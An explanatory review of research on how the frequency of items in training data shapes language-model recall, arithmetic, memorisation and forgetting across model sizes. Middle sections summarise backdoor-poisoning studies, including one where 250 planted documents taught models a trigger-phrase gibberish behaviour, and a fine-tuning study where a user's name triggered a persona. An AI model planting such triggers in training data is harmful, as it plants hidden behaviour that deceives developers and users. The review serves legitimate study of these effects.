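Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, asked whether frequency also affects how a model represents facts internally. A transformer computes an answer through many layers of complicated operations, but for some relations a much simpler calculation comes close to the same result:

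o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the list of numbers that represents the subject, such as Miles Davis, in a middle layer, and o is the list from which the model produces the answer, such as "trumpet". W and b are the same for every musician and instrument. If this works, the model is said to have a linear representation of the relation.

The researchers fitted W and b on eight examples of each relation. They then tested the fit by using it to alter a subject's representation, and tried to make the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. A relation's score is the share of these attempts that succeed, and they counted relations scoring above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

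The score had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of how often the subjects and objects of a relation appeared together. The correlations with the frequency of subjects or objects alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Scores were reliably above 0.9 once the average number of co-occurrences passed these thresholds:

| Model | Parameters | Co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 1,097 |
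| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract swaps the rounded figures for GPT-J and OLMo-7B. For the OLMo models, the researchers also examined copies saved after 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. Relations that had passed the threshold early in training were already very likely to have a linear representation, which suggests that the absolute count matters here, not only the share of the data.

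OLMo-7B needed less than half as many co-occurrences as OLMo-1B to form linear representations, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few for a conclusion about size. The slope Gu and colleagues measured would imply a much larger decrease, with a model seven times the size needing about one-ninth as many exposures. However, Gu and colleagues measured whether a model could recall a fact, not whether it formed linear representations.

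A model can recall facts without a linear representation. Given five solved examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the relation scored 0.44 for linearity. A star and its constellation had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average. The thresholds therefore don't mark the number of exposures a model needs to answer a question. They are also averages over whole relations, and individual facts within a relation can be much rarer or more common.

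Merullo and colleagues also used models to estimate how often terms occur in their training text. They trained a predictor on measurements of linearity in OLMo-7B and the probabilities that OLMo-7B gave to correct answers, then applied the predictor to GPT-J. Its estimates of how often objects occurred in GPT-J's training text were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of objects, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. Estimates for single names can still be badly wrong. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the predictor estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

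## Do larger models escape the frequency effect?

Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a BLOOM model would need about 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. Models with at most a few trillion parameters now answer most questions correctly in some tests of obscure facts. How often a fact appears in the training data still affects whether they get it right, but this effect is easy to misjudge when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%.

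### The forecast and later models

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models without search tools. They took their facts from web pages that a standard quality filter removes from training collections, and looked for pages that disagree. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and another gives 27 August. When asked what date was reported, a model can give both accounts or only one. An answer fails if it gives neither account or includes any incorrect date.

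The best model was Kimi-K3, which has more than a trillion parameters and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. It gave both accounts for 52.4% of the 1,094 questions and one account for 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 did about equally well.

These low failure rates don't mean that the models know nearly every rare fact. Pan and colleagues kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources such as Wikipedia supported each account. This removed facts found only on obscure pages and kept well-documented ones such as Mother Teresa's birth date. Having two acceptable answers also makes it easier to get at least one right.

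The results don't directly refute the forecast either, because it assumed that only the model would grow. Kandpal and colleagues also suggested training on the same text more times to improve recall of rare facts, and Pan and colleagues note that developers often repeat Wikipedia in their training data. Repetition gives a model more exposures to a fact without adding parameters. A direct test would be to ask a newer model the original rare questions and count the relevant documents in its training text.

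Even so, the forecast is a poor guide to what models need in practice to recall uncommon facts, because developers have changed the data and the training method as well as model size.

### One family at seven sizes

Comparing models within a family removes some of these differences. Pan and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with reasoning switched on:

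| Parameters | Both accounts | One account | Failed | Both accounts, as a share of answers that did not fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |
| 4 billion | 9.7% | 39.0% | 51.3% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
| 27 billion | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% | 26.0% |
| 35 billion | 21.0% | 55.9% | 23.0% | 27.3% |
| 122 billion | 28.2% | 57.2% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
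| 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% | 35.3% |

The benefit of size did not shrink among the larger models when measured by the share of failures removed. Going from 4 billion to 35 billion parameters removed 55% of failures, and going from 35 billion to 397 billion removed 63% of those that remained. The first increase raised the share of questions with at least one account by 28 points and the second by only 14.5, but the 35-billion-parameter model failed on just 23% of questions, so there was much less room to improve.

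The theory of Gu and colleagues would predict an improvement with size. At the slope they measured, a model 200 times as large could learn facts roughly 450 times as rare. This is only a rough guide for Qwen3.5, because their largest models in that experiment had 410 million parameters and they used the same data at every size. Alibaba has not disclosed the data for Qwen3.5, so the larger models may also have seen each fact more often.

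How often a model fails depends on much besides its size. GPT-OSS-120B failed on 24.5% of questions, about as often as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The newer Qwen3.6 model, also with 27 billion parameters, gave both accounts half as often as Qwen3.5.

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its training data, outsiders can't tell whether a good score came from size, data, training or some combination of them. Merullo and colleagues' method for estimating training frequencies can help when a model's parameters are public, but it requires the model's internal representations, which the developers of GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro do not provide.

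### The less common account

Pan and colleagues also looked for a frequency effect within their test. They could not count documents in the models' training data, so they counted how many pages in their web collection supported each account. They estimated the effect of each count while holding the other constant.

Models failed less often when more pages supported the more common account. An increase of one standard deviation in that page count, a typical difference between questions, was associated with 10 fewer failures per 100 questions. The same increase for the less common account was associated with 15 more answers per 100 that gave both accounts. Frequency therefore still matters for these models, although the evidence is correlational and page counts are only a proxy for frequency in the training data.

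The best models now fail so rarely that most of the effect of frequency on failures is hidden. A model that fails on 2.4% of questions has almost no room for a difference between common and rare facts. But it leaves out one account in nearly half of its answers, so the frequency of the less common account can still make a visible difference. A test that accepted only one standard answer might miss this.

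Models have evidently stored some of the accounts they leave out, because turning reasoning on or off can change whether they include them. Pan and colleagues show two cases in which a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning treated one as the consensus and left out the other. Across the Qwen3.5 family, reasoning slightly reduced the share of complete answers at 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, but raised it by 0.7 to 4.4 points at 9 billion and above. Reasoning raised the share by 14 points for GPT-5.6-Sol.

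### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues separated storage from recall more directly. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia passage. They counted a stored fact as recalled only if the model answered each of four questions correctly most of the time. Two questions were direct and two were reversed, in different wordings.

In the Gemma-3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. The share that was stored but not recalled grew, peaking at 40% without reasoning. This growth does not mean that larger models are worse at recall, because the smallest model had stored only 15% of the facts and so could have at most 15% stored but not recalled.

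GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly all the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. To find out whether rare facts were harder to store or harder to recall, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above.

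| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Recalled without reasoning, among stored facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Recalled with reasoning, among stored facts | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all facts that the model both stored and recalled without reasoning. That share is 84.2% for the most viewed pages and 59.8% for the least viewed, a gap of about 24 points. If the model had stored both groups equally well, the gap would still have been about 21 points. On these figures, the frequency effect in Gemini-3-Pro comes mostly from differences in recall, whereas in a small model such as Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, storage also differs greatly between the groups.

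However, part of the contrast comes from the scoring. To count as stored, a fact had to pass only one of two tests, each of which supplied about a hundred words of the original article. To count as recalled, it had to pass all four tests. Suppose a model has a 96% chance of passing any single test on a popular fact and a 90% chance on a rare one, and that the tests are independent. The chance of passing at least one of two is then

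1 − 0.04² = 99.8% for popular facts and 1 − 0.10² = 99.0% for rare facts

and the chance of passing all four is

0.96⁴ = 84.9% for popular facts and 0.90⁴ = 65.6% for rare facts

The same 6-point difference on each test produces a gap of less than 1 point in storage and 19 points in recall. Real answers about the same fact aren't independent, so the distortion is probably smaller than this. But the comparison can't show exactly how much of the frequency effect has moved from storage to recall.

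Models may also have failed some reversed questions about rare facts because of the reversal curse, since a fact with few mentions is less likely to appear in both orders. Differences in wording matter less, since Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in any of 104 comparisons.

The facts also all come from Wikipedia, which developers favour as a source. Even a fact on a little-read Wikipedia page may appear many times in training, because developers may train on the page repeatedly and other websites may copy it. Even a frontier model may well never store a fact that appears once on a single web page.

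### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning recovered more of the rare facts than of the popular ones. With Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20.1 points for the least viewed pages and 11.3 for the most viewed, which narrowed the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest.

A ceiling effect can explain why the gap narrowed, because the model already recalled 84.6% of the popular facts and could gain at most 15.4 points. Reasoning removed 73% of the failures on popular facts, but only 55% of those on rare facts. The model failed on rare facts 2.4 times as often as on popular ones before reasoning, and 4 times as often afterwards. Because the gap shrank in percentage points but grew as a ratio, these results are weak evidence that reasoning makes a model less sensitive to frequency.

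The answers that models recover through reasoning are evidence that a wrong answer doesn't prove a fact is missing. Reasoning adds no documents and changes no parameters, so these answers must come from information the model already had. That information may not always be the fact itself, since a model can sometimes infer an answer from related facts. Even with reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro can't recall about 17% of the facts it has stored from little-read pages.

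Reasoning also takes extra computation. The leading models could recall 10% to 20% of the facts only with reasoning. A user who turns it off to save time would therefore see a stronger frequency effect than gaps in the model's stored knowledge would explain.

### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

Frequency might matter less for tasks that a model can solve by following a rule. For example, the product of 23 and 18 does not depend on how often "23" appears in text. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three models trained on the Pile, with 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters.

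They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and asked the models to multiply or add it to numbers from 1 to 50. Their main measure was the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J, the largest of the three models, multiplied correctly 35.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was among the most frequent than when it was among the least frequent. It was more than 20 points more accurate at multiplying 24 than 23. For addition, GPT-J scored 88.2%, and the gap between the most and least frequent first numbers was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile, its training data.

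Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, and the experiment did not separate ease of multiplication from frequency. Retraining on text with altered number frequencies would be a better test.

The smaller models were less accurate, and their gaps were also much smaller, although they too did best on the common numbers. This doesn't show that small models are less sensitive to frequency. A model that gets almost everything wrong can't have a large gap. If each group contains a tenth of the questions and the overall accuracy is m percent, the gap can't exceed

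10 × m points or 10 × (100 − m) points

whichever is smaller, up to a maximum of 100. The limit is low when accuracy is near 0% and again when it is near 100%. As a model improves on a task, one would therefore expect the gap to widen before it closes, even if the way frequency affects the model doesn't change.

Converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, shows the second half of this pattern. The table shows GPT-J's results as Razeghi and colleagues gave it more solved examples. They measured each number's frequency by how often it appears near the word "decade".

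| Solved examples | Accuracy | Observed gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points | 100 points |
| 4 | 96.7% | 2.9 points | 33 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.0 points | 4 points |
| 16 | 100.0% | 0.0 points | 0 points |

The zeros in the last two rows mean little because almost no errors remained. The second row is more informative because a gap of up to 33 points was possible, but the few errors were not concentrated among the rare numbers. With four examples, GPT-J may have been applying the rule to common and rare numbers alike. Razeghi and colleagues also suggest this, but add that they may have measured the wrong frequency for this task.

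For arithmetic, the frequency effect had the same direction at all three model sizes, and the gap was largest in the largest model. With only three sizes, and low accuracy in the two smaller models, the results can't show how the underlying sensitivity to frequency changes with size. They do show that a frequency effect can disappear once a model has learned a simple rule.

### Predicting failures from the training task

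McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, developed a more general argument. They compare language models to the human spine, which evolved for walking on four legs and causes trouble on two. A model trained to predict internet text should likewise carry traces of that task into other work. They made three predictions, illustrated here with GPT-4's accuracy:

| Prediction | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
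|---|---|---|---|
| Models do better when the correct answer is probable text | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Models sometimes do better when the input is probable text | Encoding a sentence by shifting each letter 13 places | 21% | 11% |
| Models do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones | Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game, in a common or a rare version | 42% | 23% |

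Tests of five models on 11 tasks supported these predictions, though the input had a weaker effect than the output. McCoy and colleagues predict that some cases will be harder than others, not that models can't solve the harder ones, so a model could improve greatly without contradicting this prediction.

Decoding a simple cipher shows why the probability of the answer might matter. Each coded message has only one correct solution, but a model that makes mistakes in decoding is left uncertain between several. By Bayes' rule, it should combine the evidence from the letters with the probability of each message as ordinary text:

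P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) × P(message)

Suppose a model must choose between two candidate messages, and the wrong one is 20 times as probable in ordinary text as the correct one. If the letters favour the correct message by 9 to 1, its probability is 9 / (9 + 20), or about 31%, and the model would choose the wrong one. If the model reads the letters more reliably, so that they favour the correct message by 999 to 1, its probability is 999 / (999 + 20), or about 98%. The 20-to-1 ratio is the same in both cases, but it matters much less when the model is good at the task.

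This is an idealised account of what a model computes, but it suggests that better models should make fewer errors of this kind and that the remaining errors should still be concentrated in improbable answers.

### The re-test on a reasoning model

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to solve problems step by step, in addition to the ordinary training on text. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so the comparison is more about training method and general ability than number of parameters.

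The effect of answer probability persisted in all four tasks used to test it. On the cipher, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. GPT-4 had scored 51% on probable messages and 13% on improbable ones. o1-preview was much better overall, but its gap between probable and improbable messages was 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. If the groups of messages are comparable, the gap did not close.

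The effect of task frequency almost disappeared in the initial tests. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. The tasks may have been too easy to show a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder.

One task was sorting words into alphabetical order, which is common, or reverse alphabetical order, which is rare. When every word began with the letter "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better on the common version. The other task was decoding ciphers. A shift of 13 letters is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. The model decoded both equally well when the messages were probable, but did better with the common shift when the messages were improbable.

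The model also used far more reasoning tokens to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters, although its accuracy was nearly the same. But for three of the five pairs of tasks, it used about as many tokens on the rare version as on the common one.

These results suggest that the effect of task frequency became weaker in o1-preview but did not vanish. When the gap between common and rare tasks seems to have closed, it can be checked by making the tasks harder. If the gap reappears, the earlier result was at least partly a ceiling effect. The same check would be useful for factual recall, by asking about rarer facts until accuracy falls well below 100%.

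### Word frequency across a size ladder

None of these tests of arithmetic, ciphers or reasoning used a long series of models trained on the same data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* used such a series, the Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, to study ordinary next-word prediction. It measured how closely a model's predictions follow simple counts from its training text, rather than how accurate they are.

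The simplest count is the frequency of a single word. Longer sequences give more specific predictions. The probability of "vein" after "portal", for example, is

P(vein | portal) = count("portal vein") / count("portal")

The researchers calculated such probabilities for sequences of up to five words and compared them with the models' predictions for words in sentences not in the training data. Early in training, the models' predictions came to resemble single-word frequencies. They then came to resemble the probabilities from two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on, while becoming less similar to the simpler counts.

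This order was the same at every size, but larger models' predictions correlated less with the simplest frequencies. The researchers suggest that small models may have to rely more on short sequences because they lack the capacity to learn more complex relations. A ceiling on accuracy can't explain the difference, because the researchers measured the correlation between two sets of probabilities.

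For ordinary text, the influence of single-word frequency weakens as models grow, up to 12 billion parameters. It is partly replaced by the frequency of longer sequences, which is also a statistic of the training data. A larger model may still depend on how often a word has followed the ones before it, even if it depends less on how common the word is.

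## Is it the number of occurrences or their share of the data that matters?

"Frequency" can mean how many times an item occurs in the training text or what share of the text it makes up. Within a single collection the two are proportional, so the difference hardly matters. But when the collection grows, as it usually does when developers train a larger model, an item's count can rise while its share stays the same.

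Suppose that 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each are enough to teach a behaviour to a model trained on 10 billion tokens. They contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.0042% of the text. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, the same 250 documents make up only 0.00042%. They will still be enough if the behaviour depends on the number of exposures, but if it depends on the share, the model will need 2,500 documents to keep that share the same.

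A larger collection of text contains more mentions of an ordinary fact, but they make up the same share of the text. Recall of the fact should therefore improve if it depends on the number of mentions, and stay the same if it depends on their share.

### A near-constant number of documents

The main evidence that the number of occurrences matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted documents in pretraining data to teach models to produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

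The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and were trained from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. No model learned the behaviour from 100 planted documents, but every model learned it from 250, even though those documents' share of the text fell from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest. Models of different sizes also learned the behaviour at similar stages of training, after processing similar numbers of planted documents.

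Model size and the amount of text grew together in this series, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The extra text might have weakened the effect of the planted documents, while the larger models needed fewer of them. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Again 250 documents were enough. The number needed was therefore always between 100 and 250, so it changed by less than a factor of 2.5 while the amount of text changed by a factor of 4. This is good evidence against a fixed share, which would have required four times as many documents, but the number needed could still have changed moderately.

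The count also mattered most when Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a different planted behaviour, and when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the fine-tuning experiment, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. However, the Pythia model needed more planted examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive parameter updates to learn the behaviour. It would then learn less from many exposures in one update than from the same number spread over several.

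All these behaviours were simple, and more complex ones may require more examples. The researchers did not test whether behaviours learned in pretraining survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the Pythia model, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

### The same text in a larger collection

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found that the size of the collection did matter. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, repeating each item a randomly assigned number of times between 0 and 256. They trained one version of each model on 100 billion tokens and another on 500 billion. The inserted material was the same in both, so its share of the training text fell from 0.08% to 0.016%.

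In nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the same number of copies when it trained on the larger collection. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on an item's frequency relative to the size of the collection. Their comparison shows that the count alone is not enough to predict memorisation. To show that the share alone is enough, researchers would have to find that five times as many copies in the larger collection produce the same memorisation as the original number in the smaller one.

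Model size also mattered. When both models were trained on 500 billion tokens, the larger one memorised more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies.

Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion parameters, using the extra texts during only part of training. When the texts appeared in the first quarter, the model had forgotten them by the end of training. When they appeared in the last quarter, the model had memorised more than one trained on them throughout. The number of copies and their share of the whole collection were the same in both cases, so neither statistic can explain the difference.

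### Forgetting and the length of training

Forgetting could explain why the number of occurrences seems to matter in one experiment and their share of the data in another. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training text and varied model size and the amount of text separately. With 7 billion tokens of training text, repeating a question four times raised accuracy on it by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. In the smaller model, 12 repetitions raised accuracy by 18 points after training on about 5 billion tokens, but had no detectable effect after about 37 billion.

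The next table gives the accuracy of models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, for questions that appeared 0, 4, 12 or 144 times in training.

| Parameters | 0 times | 4 times | 12 times | 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

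The largest model trained on about 13 times as much text as the smallest, so four repetitions made up about a thirteenth as large a share of its data. Yet the accuracy gain from four repetitions rose from 6 points in the smallest model to 16 in the largest. The gain from 144 repetitions fell from 54 points to 43 because the larger models had less room to improve. They did better on questions that weren't in their training data, while all four models correctly answered about 96% of the questions repeated 144 times.

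Bordt and colleagues then inserted the questions during only one early stretch of a longer run. After the 124-million-parameter model had trained on about 12.5 billion more tokens, even 144 repetitions no longer affected accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the questions repeated 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage. It attributes this to differences between the groups of questions. Complete forgetting seems to require new text, because some of the effect remained when Bordt and colleagues instead repeated the same 100 million tokens in the later training.

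One cause of forgetting is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The fraction of an earlier update that remains after k further updates is approximately

e^(−γ × λ × k)

where γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% remains after 100,000 updates. The models forgot the questions faster than this formula implies, so weight decay is only part of the explanation.

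Larger models also seem to forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into the training data of two OLMo models, one with 5.9 times as many parameters as the other. The larger model took roughly 5.9 times as many further training tokens to forget the same amount.

A simple calculation shows how this could reconcile the results. Suppose that the effects of separate exposures add up, and that each effect fades exponentially, falling to about 37% of its original strength after T further tokens. If n exposures occur at even intervals in a collection of D tokens, the effect left at the end of training equals that of

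n × (T/D) × (1 − e^(−D/T))

fresh exposures. For the 250 documents in the earlier example, this gives:

| Fading time, T | Left after 10 billion tokens | Left after 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 158 | 25 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 249 | 238 |
| 10 billion tokens in a small model, 100 billion in a large one | 158 | 158 |

The outcome depends mostly on the share when the documents' effect fades quickly compared with the length of training (first row), and on the count when it fades slowly (second row). In the third row, the fading time grows with the model just as the collection does, so the count seems to decide the outcome. If only the collection grew, the same documents would have less effect.

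The third row resembles what Bordt and colleagues found when model size and data grew together. But the evidence that fading time grows in proportion to model size comes from only two models, and the calculation ignores any benefit from spacing out the repetitions. Models in Bordt and colleagues' experiments remembered questions best when the repetitions were spread throughout training, whereas Wei and colleagues found the most memorisation when all the copies came at the end.

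### A threshold that falls as models grow

Limited capacity can keep a model from learning a fact in the first place, unlike forgetting, which affects what it has already learned. In Gu and colleagues' theory, a fact is worth storing only if no other use of the same capacity would lower the average loss more. If the rest of the text grows tenfold, the same mentions of a fact contribute a tenth as much to that average, so the theory sets the threshold for learning a fact as a share of the data.

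All the facts in a specialised source can cross this threshold together if they are equally common. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture of web text and 1.28 million invented biographies. The model's accuracy on the biographies was near zero when they made up 30% of the mixture and about 80% when they made up 40%. Models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold. Models learning to calculate the slope of a line had one too, which suggests the effect is not limited to facts.

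Each fact's share of the data matters here, as well as the source's share. Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies at random but kept the source's share of the mixture the same, so each remaining biography appeared more often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead of half, accuracy was still near zero.

Their results also show a count-based rule failing within a single model. When biographies made up between 40% and 80% of the training data for a 70-million-parameter model, halving their share roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, so the number of exposures needed stayed about the same. Below 40%, the model needed many more exposures. At 25%, it needed more than twice as much training as even an exponential trend had predicted.

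A threshold based on share can look like a constant count when larger models are trained on more data. From the 600-million to the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues, the share of the training data made up by 250 documents fell by a factor of about 22. If the threshold share fell with model size at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, it would drop by a factor of about 35 over the same range. The number of documents needed would then fall by a factor of 1.6, too little to detect in an experiment that tested only 100, 250 and 500 documents.

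This extrapolates a slope measured on small models and invented biographies to much larger models and a different behaviour. It also doesn't explain why 250 documents were still enough when the same model trained on four times as much text, since a fixed threshold share would have required four times as many documents. Capacity probably didn't limit learning in that experiment.

Where capacity does limit learning, results from a small model can be misleading about a larger one. Adding a specialised source to the training data leaves less room for web text, and if the source's share is below the threshold, the small model learns almost nothing from it. The best mixture for that model would leave the source out. But the measured slope implies that the threshold is about 14 times lower for a model ten times as large, so the larger model might learn most of the same source. Gu and colleagues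 therefore warn against choosing data for large models solely by how well small ones perform.

### What the model has to learn

The three kinds of experiment also required models to learn different things. A trigger is a single association that applies to every planted document and improves many predictions in each. It probably takes little capacity, so a model may mainly need enough updates to learn it. A passage learned word for word contains far more detail, which further training may disturb more easily. Learning hundreds of thousands of biographies takes more capacity with each person added. These differences fit the results, but the experiments also differed in their models, data and measures, so the results don't establish that the kind of material is responsible.

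Adding other training data can strengthen an effect instead of diluting it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned models to answer requests for the name of a bird. In 600 examples, the user was called Michael and the answer was an old American name no longer in use. After training on these alone, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers when Michael asked about other subjects. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which other users were given bird names still in use. The old names now made up only 3% of the data, but the persona appeared in 71.9% of answers to Michael.

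Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples provided a contrast, because only the name Michael then distinguished the old-fashioned answers from the modern ones. Without these examples, the model could associate the old-fashioned style with questions about birds in general. The number of old-fashioned examples still mattered. A Gemma model showed the persona in 77.3% of answers when the dataset contained 600 of them, but in only 7.7% when a dataset of the same total size contained 100.

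For the overall quality of a model's predictions, the share is a more natural measure, because quality is an average over all kinds of text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with one trained on clean text. They measured the damage by the relative increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The increase was approximately

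C × ε^a

Halving the corrupted share would halve the damage if a were 1, but reduce it by only 29% if a were 0.5. Both C and a changed during training, and both rose with model size when each model had trained for the length recommended by an earlier scaling rule. So even where the share is the right measure, we can't directly infer the damage it causes in a larger model from the damage it causes in a small one.

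## How can small models be used to test whether a data-based explanation will hold?

An experiment on one small model can show that a property of the training data affects behaviour at that size. Predicting the effect in a larger model takes measurements at several sizes, in six steps:

1. State which claim the test is about: the direction of the effect, its mathematical form, its threshold or slope, or the visible behaviour.
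2. Define the statistic so that researchers can count it in real training text.
3. Change the statistic in the training data and train again, instead of only looking for a correlation.
4. Repeat the change on a size ladder, using the same data in the same order for every model.
5. Fit an equation that allows the strength of the effect to change with size.
6. Predict the result for a larger model, and only then test that model.

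### From a claim to a count

Experiments on small models can often show which of two text collections will be better for training a larger model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 collections. For about 80% of the pairs of collections, the one that was better for a model with 150 million parameters was also better for one with 1 billion, compared with 50% for guessing. This helps a developer choose between collections using only about 2% of the computing power the larger model needs. But a small model can rank two collections correctly without showing how large the difference will be at a larger size, so the result supports claims about the direction of a difference, not about a threshold or slope.

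A count should cover the text a model processed in training, which can differ from the published collection. Each model in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained on about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens, so some documents were never used. A second version of each model made about one and a half passes over a 207-billion-token copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. A fact mentioned once could therefore appear zero times in the first version's training and twice in the second's. Biderman and colleagues provide a program that reconstructs the text used at each step, so these appearances can be counted exactly.

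### Changing part of a training run

Kandpal and colleagues trained a whole model again after deleting documents. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used a cheaper method that repeats only a short stretch of training. They applied it to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters:

1. Find facts that the model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and continued to answer correctly later.
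2. Search the text used just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as France and Paris.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones, return to the previous checkpoint, and repeat the stretch with all other text in the same order.

Accuracy on the selected facts fell at both sizes, while accuracy on all other facts barely changed. The loss therefore did not come from a general weakening of the model, a possibility that the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues could not fully exclude. Conversely, when the researchers moved relevant documents to an earlier stretch, the models learned more of the facts early.

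Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each of these runs five times, because even identical text and starting parameters gave slightly different results. They attribute this to noise from dividing the work among many processors. Another problem is that a model may have got some of the selected facts right by luck. In a similar experiment with three sets of multiple-choice questions, models that repeated the stretch with unaltered text answered only 78% to 90% of the selected questions correctly. An altered run should therefore be compared with an unaltered repeat, not with a score of 100%.

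### Keeping everything but size the same

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the frequency of gendered pronouns in training text causes stereotyped answers about occupations. For Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Stereotyped answers on WinoBias, a test that pairs pronouns with occupations, became less common at all four sizes. The largest model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

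Biderman and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size. On a second test, CrowS-Pairs, bias also fell most in the larger models, but these were more biased to begin with and so had more room to improve.

When Nadkarni and colleagues changed pronouns in the training text of OLMo 2, bias again fell at both sizes, but it fell more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model trained on altered text for 500 steps, starting at step 5,500, and the larger one for 150 steps, starting at step 2,000. Because the timing and length of the intervention differed along with model size, the result does not show that the trend with size reverses. The Pythia experiment, by contrast, changed the same text at the same point for every size.

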